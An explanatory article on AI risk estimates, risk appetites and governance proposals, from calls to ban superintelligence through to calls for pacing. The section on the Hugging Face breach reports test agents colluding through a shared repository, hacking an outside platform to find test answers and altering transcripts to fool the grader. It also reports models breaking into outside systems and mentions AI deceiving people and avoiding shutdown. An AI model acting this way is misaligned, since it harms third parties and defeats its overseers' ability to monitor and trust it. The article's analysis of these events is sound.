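# Public and elite risk appetites about AI, from calls for bans to calls for unrestricted acceleration

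## Risk estimates, risk appetites and the range of positions on AI

Proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) vary unusually widely, from a worldwide ban on the most advanced systems to having companies build them as fast as they can, with few or no AI-specific rules. Any such proposal rests on two judgments: a risk estimate, which is how likely someone thinks a harm is, and a risk appetite, which is how much risk that person will accept for an expected benefit. Whether someone wants to slow AI down or speed it up therefore doesn't reliably show whether they are pessimistic or optimistic about the technology. In public debate, however, people tend to merge the two judgments and assume that anyone who wants to slow AI down is a pessimist and anyone who wants to speed it up is an optimist.

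Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition follows the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition and comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Some writers include the danger in the definition. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and "which no human can control". Anyone who accepts that definition has already accepted much of the case for a ban. The institute's definition leaves open whether humans could control such a system, and people's risk estimates depend on how they answer that question.

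A person's p(doom) is their estimated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions of a comparable catastrophe vary. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers were asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites estimates ranging from effectively zero for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99% for the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

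### The Faust parameter

To decide whether to go ahead with AI, a person needs both a p(doom) and a maximum acceptable risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still proceed. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called this maximum the "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sells his soul for knowledge. He defined it as the largest probability of existential catastrophe someone would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those questions have answers. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

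Some readers took the figure for a forecast, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who asked Aaronson why he thought the probability was "merely" 2%. In his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that he had never said it was. He then estimated the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and this also happened to be about 2%. He gave at least a similar chance to its playing a central role in saving humanity, and he favored proceeding with extreme caution. He also stressed that the phrasing matters a great deal, because his probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century was far higher than 2%, and he expected AI to be involved somehow.

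Aaronson's estimate of the risk and the limit he would accept were both 2%, but either could change without the other. An early commenter on the first post did not dispute the limit but argued that no reasonable person could put the risk below about 30%, so Aaronson's position was inconsistent by his own standard. Aaronson has since become much more pessimistic. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) concedes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known prophet of AI doom, was right about the greatest challenge facing civilization. If Aaronson's limit were still 2% and his estimate had risen above it, then by his 2023 reasoning he should now want to stop, even though his appetite for risk had not changed.

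In 2023 Aaronson imagined a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. By late November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved it, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. The Faust parameter describes a single gamble for all the answers. In practice, answers like this one come gradually, so people have to decide at each point how much danger to accept for the next one.

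### Three people and two numbers

Suppose three people are deciding whether companies should build superintelligence. Ana and Ben both put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Chloe puts it at 0.1%.

| | Risk estimate | Maximum acceptable risk | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 1% | Opposes building |
| Ben | 5% | 20% | Favors building |
| Chloe | 0.1% | 1% | Favors building |

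Ana and Ben agree about how dangerous AI is but want opposite policies, because they accept different levels of risk. Chloe is as cautious as Ana but votes with Ben, because her estimate of the danger differs from Ana's. A person's risk appetite therefore can't be inferred from their policy position alone, which shows only whether their estimate of the risk is above or below the limit they accept.

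Evidence that the true risk is nearer 5% should therefore turn Chloe against building, but it would not change Ben's position, because he already believed that. To persuade him, Ana would have to argue about what the gamble is worth or who has the right to take it.

### From a permanent ban to unrestricted acceleration

Positions on advanced AI fall into a rough order, from the most restrictive to the least.

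1. Under a permanent ban, nobody may ever build superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry gave a reason that points this way, quoted by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*: such a system would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control.
2. A conditional prohibition lasts until stated conditions hold. The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which Fry signed, has two: broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.
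3. A temporary pause stops the training of the largest systems for a time. At a London march in November 2026, a protester asked for an "immediate moratorium" until people can do such training safely, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.
4. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed this as chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.
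5. Mandatory standards are safety and security requirements that developers must meet by law, whatever speed they build at.
6. Light-touch rules leave most decisions to the companies and rely on voluntary testing and on general law, such as liability for damage.
7. Unrestricted acceleration means building as fast as possible with few or no AI-specific restrictions, as the movement called effective accelerationism urges.

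These positions overlap, since a pause that lasts until training is safe works much like a conditional prohibition. A developer might well find the pause more restrictive, because it stops work already under way, while the prohibition covers only superintelligence. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the October 2025 call, said that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

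People also hold several of these positions at once, for different systems. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, combines a conditional prohibition on superintelligence with mandatory off-switches for powerful AI and independent oversight of highly autonomous systems. Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, but wants other AI development to continue for defense and competitiveness. He rejects pacing, arguing that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". A supporter of pacing would reply that slowing down does mitigate the threat if researchers can use the extra time to make the systems safe. This disagreement is about whether safety research can succeed, which does not depend on either side's risk appetite.

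### What else moves people along the range

A person's maximum acceptable risk depends heavily on the benefit they expect. Let *B* be how good they think success would be, and *L* how bad they think a catastrophe would be, both compared with a world without the technology. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, going ahead is worth it on average when (1 − *p*) × *B* exceeds *p* × *L*. The maximum acceptable risk is therefore *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*). This limit is 1% for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, and 20% for someone who thinks it would be only four times as bad. So Ben may accept more risk than Ana just because he expects more from AI, even if he is no more reckless by temperament. Economists have built fuller versions of this calculation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, examines the maximum probability of doom that a benevolent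 social planner would tolerate for faster growth.

Someone who thinks the alternative to building AI now is building it two years later should accept much less risk than someone who thinks the alternative is never building it, because the delay would lose only two years of benefits. Those two years could still matter a great deal. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. He nevertheless argues that an extra year or two, well spent on safety, could greatly reduce the risk.

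Caution may also carry dangers. Aaronson gave the example in 2023 of activists who fought nuclear power, sure that they were saving the world, but drove up its cost and deepened the world's reliance on fossil fuels. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in the online magazine Persuasion, argues that advanced AI might help to prevent asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and new viruses. If that is right, the comparison has to include the probability of catastrophe in a world without advanced AI.

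People's appetite for risk also depends on which harm they have in mind. Amodei's list of serious risks includes loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. A person might accept a 30% chance of large job losses but refuse a 1% chance of extinction, because societies can recover from only the first. Different fears also lead to different policies. A ban on superintelligence would do nothing for a translator who is losing work to today's chatbots, and security standards might stop a good deal of hacking without reducing the risk of extinction. A low estimate of one harm can still go with a fairly strict policy. The reply to Miotti treats the extinction scenario as a science-fiction trope, yet supports clear government-mandated standards and independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems.

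Beliefs about rivals can override all of this. Suppose an executive puts the risk at 5% if her own company builds superintelligence first and 8% if a careless competitor does. If she is certain that one of them will, building it first lowers the risk from 8% to 5%, so she should build it even if her appetite for risk is close to zero. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he is taking part in the race because he thinks superintelligence would come even without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That paper treats the race as a collective action problem, in which developers who worry about catastrophe cannot avert it by stopping alone. Amodei has a similar worry about authoritarian governments.

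The weak point in this reasoning is the executive's certainty about her competitor. If she is wrong, she has added five points of risk to a world that had none from this source, and she may have started the race she feared. Aaronson's friends raised this concern in 2023, when they asked him whether OpenAI had baited Google into competing.

### One line or two axes

Ranking the seven positions by how much restriction people want leaves out other differences between them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts views by two questions instead, so they no longer fit a single ranking. The vertical axis of its chart is how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis is how seriously they take the downstream bottlenecks, meaning the regulations, professional norms and slow organizations that stand between a new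 capability and any effect on people's lives.

The top left quadrant is what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. Many AI chief executives hold this belief, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower capability growth as the main way to keep society safe. An executive racing to build superintelligence and a campaigner trying to outlaw it belong near opposite ends of the line, but they are close together on this chart. People in the bottom right treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The three researchers place themselves in the top right, which they think has too few people in it.

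Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A skeptic answers that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept the skeptic's point and then ask how to make drug testing faster. Proposals like this, and their call to make society more resilient to AI's harms, don't fit obviously on a scale from a ban to acceleration, and their view is not a compromise between the two ends. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already tried to explain, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, why a "middle ground" is hard to find between their outlook and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

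The objection is a good one against anyone who uses the line to describe whole worldviews, but the line still orders answers to the narrower question of how tightly to restrict the building of advanced AI. Neither axis of the chart measures how much danger a person will accept, so two people in its top left corner can want opposite things for the same reason that Ana and Ben do.

### What people say and what they do

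Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. With AI, the two can seem to conflict. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Yet he describes OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company, as Miotti noted in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. When the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", as Anderson Morris reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*.

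Some of the builders may have an enormous appetite for risk, but their conduct doesn't establish it. The word "could" is compatible with a probability of 1% or 50%, and Coxon was describing other people's beliefs. The builders might also act this way because they have very high hopes for the technology, are convinced that a rival would build it anyway, or privately estimate the risk to be much lower than the public warnings suggest. Amodei acknowledges that critics regard such warnings from Anthropic as hype. Inferring risk appetite from conduct has the same problem as inferring it from a policy position, because the observer sees one choice and has to guess at several numbers behind it.

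An AI developer's choice also differs from the usual cases of revealed preference, in which the chooser bears most of the consequences. A mountaineer who accepts a 2% chance of death risks their own life, while a company that accepts a 2% chance of extinction risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would accept no such risk.

Conduct is most informative about risk appetite when it involves a sacrifice and the actor had a real alternative. Signing a statement requires little sacrifice. In April 2026 Anthropic passed up customers by withholding its Mythos model from wide release because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. That is fair evidence that the company has a limited appetite for the risk of hacking, but much weaker evidence about how much extinction risk it will accept while it goes on training stronger models.

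## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Public opposition would therefore keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

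The call specifies no lawmaker, technical threshold or penalty. The Future of Life Institute wanted it to create common knowledge, meaning that people who oppose a rush to superintelligence would learn how many others do and know that everyone else can see this too.

The list of signatories starts with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. It also includes Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; Prince Harry; and several evangelical leaders. The organizers hoped that recruiting Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck would appeal to Trump's movement, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan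 join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

The statement launched in October 2025, although the Future of Life Institute's press release, by Hardin, now carries the date March 27, 2026. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs* (Nolan, 2025) covered the launch for Fortune the same day. The number of signatures is uncertain. The institute reported more than 15,000 on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total above 50,000 soon afterwards. In June 2026 the institute's page of open letters showed 134,015, but in July the statement's site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Going by the lower count, at least 71,000 people had signed by July.

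### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute had made a more immediate demand in March 2023, when it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatories. The laboratories continued training. Elon Musk signed the letter and then started a competing laboratory, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

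Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement contained no request, so chief executives could sign it and continue building AI. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

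Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places the 2025 demand between the earlier pause letter and the warning that followed it. It is more prescriptive than the warning but, unlike the pause letter, would leave ordinary AI alone. He signed the warning and the 2025 statement but not the pause letter, which he thinks did lasting damage because opponents still use it to mock anyone who raises the danger of extinction. He also pointed out that the loudest critics of the 2025 statement did not expect superintelligence for some years, so on their own forecast the ban would hardly affect AI development in the meantime. In one way, however, the prohibition is the most demanding of the three, because it has no end date.

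Politicians and other groups have since taken up the demand. Unions including the American Federation of Teachers backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the demand almost word for word. On September 8, 2026, the British member of parliament Alex Sobel introduced what Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation in the United States. The Center for AI Safety has also gone beyond its 2023 warning by promising to deliver to lawmakers the pledge in Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, which calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Later in September, after world leaders spoke at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcoming calls for pacing, the approach Amodei had proposed, but asking for practical solutions.

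### The enforced halt that MIRI proposes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, want something much stricter. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Soares supported the October statement, though he would have worded it differently. In Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), he proposes that the United States and China treat advanced AI chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring.

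Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI worked out the details of a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would limit the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that chips could perform to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit for its R1 model, so the agreement would forbid new training on the scale of a model that people were already using in 2025, though they could keep using R1 itself.

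The agreement would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They propose this because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the agreement's computation limit could achieve what would now take 243 times as much computation. A single invention can also speed up progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

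Verification would start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized ones. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips in these facilities were running existing models or training new ones. To monitor research, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which they consider practical because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Countries would enforce these rules with export controls and sanctions at first, and could take stronger action to disrupt a project if those failed.

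The halt might last decades. The suggested conditions for ending it include years of demonstrated success in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, but not public buy-in.

Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is the likely result, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This argument depends on risk appetite, so it would not persuade someone like Ben, who would accept 20%. Soares argues similarly that if a bus is heading for a cliff, people should stop it before they discuss the exact odds of surviving. People lose almost nothing by stopping a bus, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their halt would mean giving up beneficial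 AI, surrendering the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. People who expect a great deal from AI would therefore want to discuss the odds first.

### What the institute's poll asked

The Future of Life Institute released its statement with a survey of 2,000 US adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette carried out between September 29 and October 5, 2025. In the survey, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The survey also covered "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks.

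| When should developers build it? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The shares for normal business processes and the 34% come from subtracting one published figure from another. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) groups the first two answers as "not bought in" and the last two as "bought in".

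The breakdown supports the 64% figure, but not all of the institute's claims about the poll. Its president, Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including the 11% who were content with normal business processes and people whose views were ambiguous or who gave none of these answers. The press release also describes the 5% who chose the fastest option as supporters of the status quo, although someone who likes things as they are might well have chosen normal business processes.

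People's answers to other questions were less consistent. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), respondents rated several approaches to regulation one at a time, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, while 64% supported an immediate pause. Among people who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can do, an immediate pause was one of the three most popular approaches, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. A forced-choice question, like the one the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters in June 2026, at least requires people to choose between options.

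Of the respondents who scored highest on the same quiz, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. But the quiz tested whether people knew that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. A high score therefore partly measures awareness of the dangers, so it isn't surprising that high scorers were more cautious. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, so familiarity with the technology can also go with the opposite view.

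The institute campaigns for the position its survey found support for. In early 2026 it launched an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", in five US states. This is a good reason to rely more on the individual answers than on the institute's summaries of them, but it doesn't make the survey wrong. The description of superhuman AI that respondents read mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks. The survey sampled only Americans, so it can't show whether people elsewhere would agree to superintelligence, which would affect them too.

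### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, became the statement's most prominent critic. He debated it with Tegmark on a podcast (transcript in Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*).

Ball thinks superintelligence is too vague an idea to put in a law, and he distrusts whoever would have to decide that it was safe. He wouldn't worry much about the verdict if the Supreme Court voted on whether a particular model was likely to take over the world. But he expects that any real body would include unions and other interested parties, who might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence, and that companies would instead have to persuade independent experts that their products met safety standards, as drug makers do with the Food and Drug Administration. He compared the vague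 statement to early calls to outlaw child pornography, which came before anyone had settled the legal definitions.

Tegmark's reply describes a workable system, but not quite the one in the statement. The statement requires a broad scientific consensus, which gives a large minority of scientists something like a veto, whereas an agency can approve a product while scientists still disagree about it. Experts disagree so widely about the risk of extinction that such a consensus is a long way off. Tegmark said in the debate that he would be happy to begin by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a model will not overthrow the US government. Ball remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself.

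Ball also doubts that anyone can show superintelligence to be safe without building at least large parts of it. If only an approved group may do that work, it gains a monopoly over the world's most powerful technology, and Ball fears tyranny more than any other outcome. He told other critics and supporters online that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "never". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he took the "until" clause to be a concession to people like Ball.

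Tegmark's comparison with medicine doesn't answer this objection, because companies make a drug before they test it. His comparison with nuclear reactors is better, because anyone who wants to build one must first calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years. But engineers can make that calculation because they understand how reactors fail, and nobody understands superintelligence nearly as well. Scher and colleagues would look for evidence in a record of solving alignment problems, followed by a single, globally monitored project. That project might be safer than a race, but it comes close to the monopoly Ball warns about. Scher and colleagues answer that the race itself could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence, with little public oversight.

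Ball doubts that governments would cooperate on a ban, and argues that without global coordination somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. Scher and colleagues agree that a ban in one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Tegmark thinks China has its own reasons to stop, because the Communist Party would not let a company build something that could overthrow it. As evidence, he cites Musk's account of warning senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running their country. According to Tegmark, China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. The motive is plausible, but a secondhand story about one meeting is weak evidence of what China would do if it thought it could control the technology.

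Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, considers a treaty with China a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He also told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing. They would start with smaller confidence-building steps and use on-site inspectors until on-chip monitoring devices were ready. Harris doesn't rule out a deal. He expects an AI disaster with a large death toll to bring Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate directly, and he wants enforcement tools ready before then.

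### What the signatories share

The signatories did not unite around a shared estimate of the risk. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control of superintelligence above 90% if governments do nothing to regulate it. In 2023 Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI would turn out catastrophically. Many other signatories have given no number, and Stuart Russell, in his comment, relies on the developers' own view that there is a significant chance of extinction. Different estimates explain much of the disagreement between Tegmark and Ball, who put his at around 0.01%. But Ball's fear of tyranny would still give him a reason to oppose a ban if he raised that figure.

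Ball suggested that many signatories had vaguer worries than extinction, and Tegmark agreed. He had talked to many of the early signatories and found that their reasons varied widely. Mullen saw losing control of AI as a threat to national security. Bannon feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and some religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity.

Many signatories say that superintelligence is unnecessary. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both used that word, and Stephen Fry wrote that there was no need to reach for it. They all expect controllable AI tools to deliver the benefits people want. In the formula *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*), this makes *B* small, because *B* counts only the benefits superintelligence would add to those tools. Even someone with an ordinary appetite for risk should accept almost none if they think superintelligence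 would add almost nothing. The musician will.i.am, who has embraced AI in his own work, could sign without contradicting himself.

The statement's demand for public consent is separate from its demand for safety. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that none of the developers had been "asking humanity if this is OK". Someone who takes this seriously can oppose building superintelligence even at zero risk of extinction, because the decision would still belong to the public. It is less clear how to tell when the public has agreed. Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", meaning AI that matches humans across the board, or people would be angry and not let it build the technology. A successful advertising campaign might secure public consent without making anyone safer, which is presumably why the signatories also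 asked for a scientific consensus.

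## The AI companies' call to slow down in 2026

In 2026, people who build the most advanced AI systems called for progress to slow and for governments to help competitors slow down together. They did not ask for a ban on superintelligence.

In June, Anthropic was the first of the companies to call for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow AI development, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). It would slow down only if its rivals did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also worried that governments were too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say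 hello. He wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### The Hugging Face breach and the petition

In July, OpenAI was using an internal test called ExploitGym to measure how well unreleased AI could exploit software flaws. The AI worked as a group of agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, inside sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate them. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents began communicating through a software repository their sandboxes shared. They then worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because they believed they would find some of the test's answers there. They also altered the transcripts of their activities to trick the automated grader.

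The July breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but Amodei was alarmed that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The breach is good evidence that such agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not intend, but it is weak evidence about how soon they could control the internet.

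Days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reported that three versions of its Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests, because a configuration error had given them internet access. It announced a fourth case on September 9.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition to the US government. "Frontier" means the most advanced AI. A copy saved that day lists 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026), and by early August the blogger Simon Willison counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the petition as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

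The signatories believed that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked for the tools to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder noted that they disagreed with one another. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of their appetite for risk, because someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both want the ability to slow down.

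The petition also explained that companies could not act alone because each is under intense competitive pressure to keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two players would both do better if they both cooperated, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does.

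### The resignation and the essay

The pressure grew in early September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

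On September 9, reports appeared that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In a public thread, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wanted AI companies to coordinate, and thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

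Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said the subject had been a primary topic of discussion at his company in recent weeks, as Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reported. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right and reposted one of his own warnings from 2023. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Of the three, only Altman made a specific promise, to adopt the first step of Amodei's plan.

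### How pacing would work

Unlike a pause, pacing lets companies keep training models, but they take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying alignment on them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks safety researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so extra time is now much more valuable.

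His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
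2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Antitrust law may forbid rivals to make some of these agreements, so they need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

For the third step, Amodei described several increasingly difficult levels of agreement. The most feasible is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The next levels are tests of models before release and then a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. The highest is a full pause, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains.

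Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with a deterrent. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty similarly left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Embedded evaluators would help with verification inside American companies, but China seems very unlikely to admit them.

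The same article applies a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a two-player AI race. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In some cases both sides pause, and in others both race. In one case, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. Amodei fears roughly this from China, and he wants to withhold chips and prevent the theft of models. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and a shortage of chips does not end it. That would be a reason to give Beijing much more evidence about incidents. But chip controls could still give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to work on safety, even without China's agreement.

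Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. But he also writes, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his own figures, the United States could not slow down alone for as long as he wants without losing the lead he wants to keep, so it would need either a wider lead or a deal.

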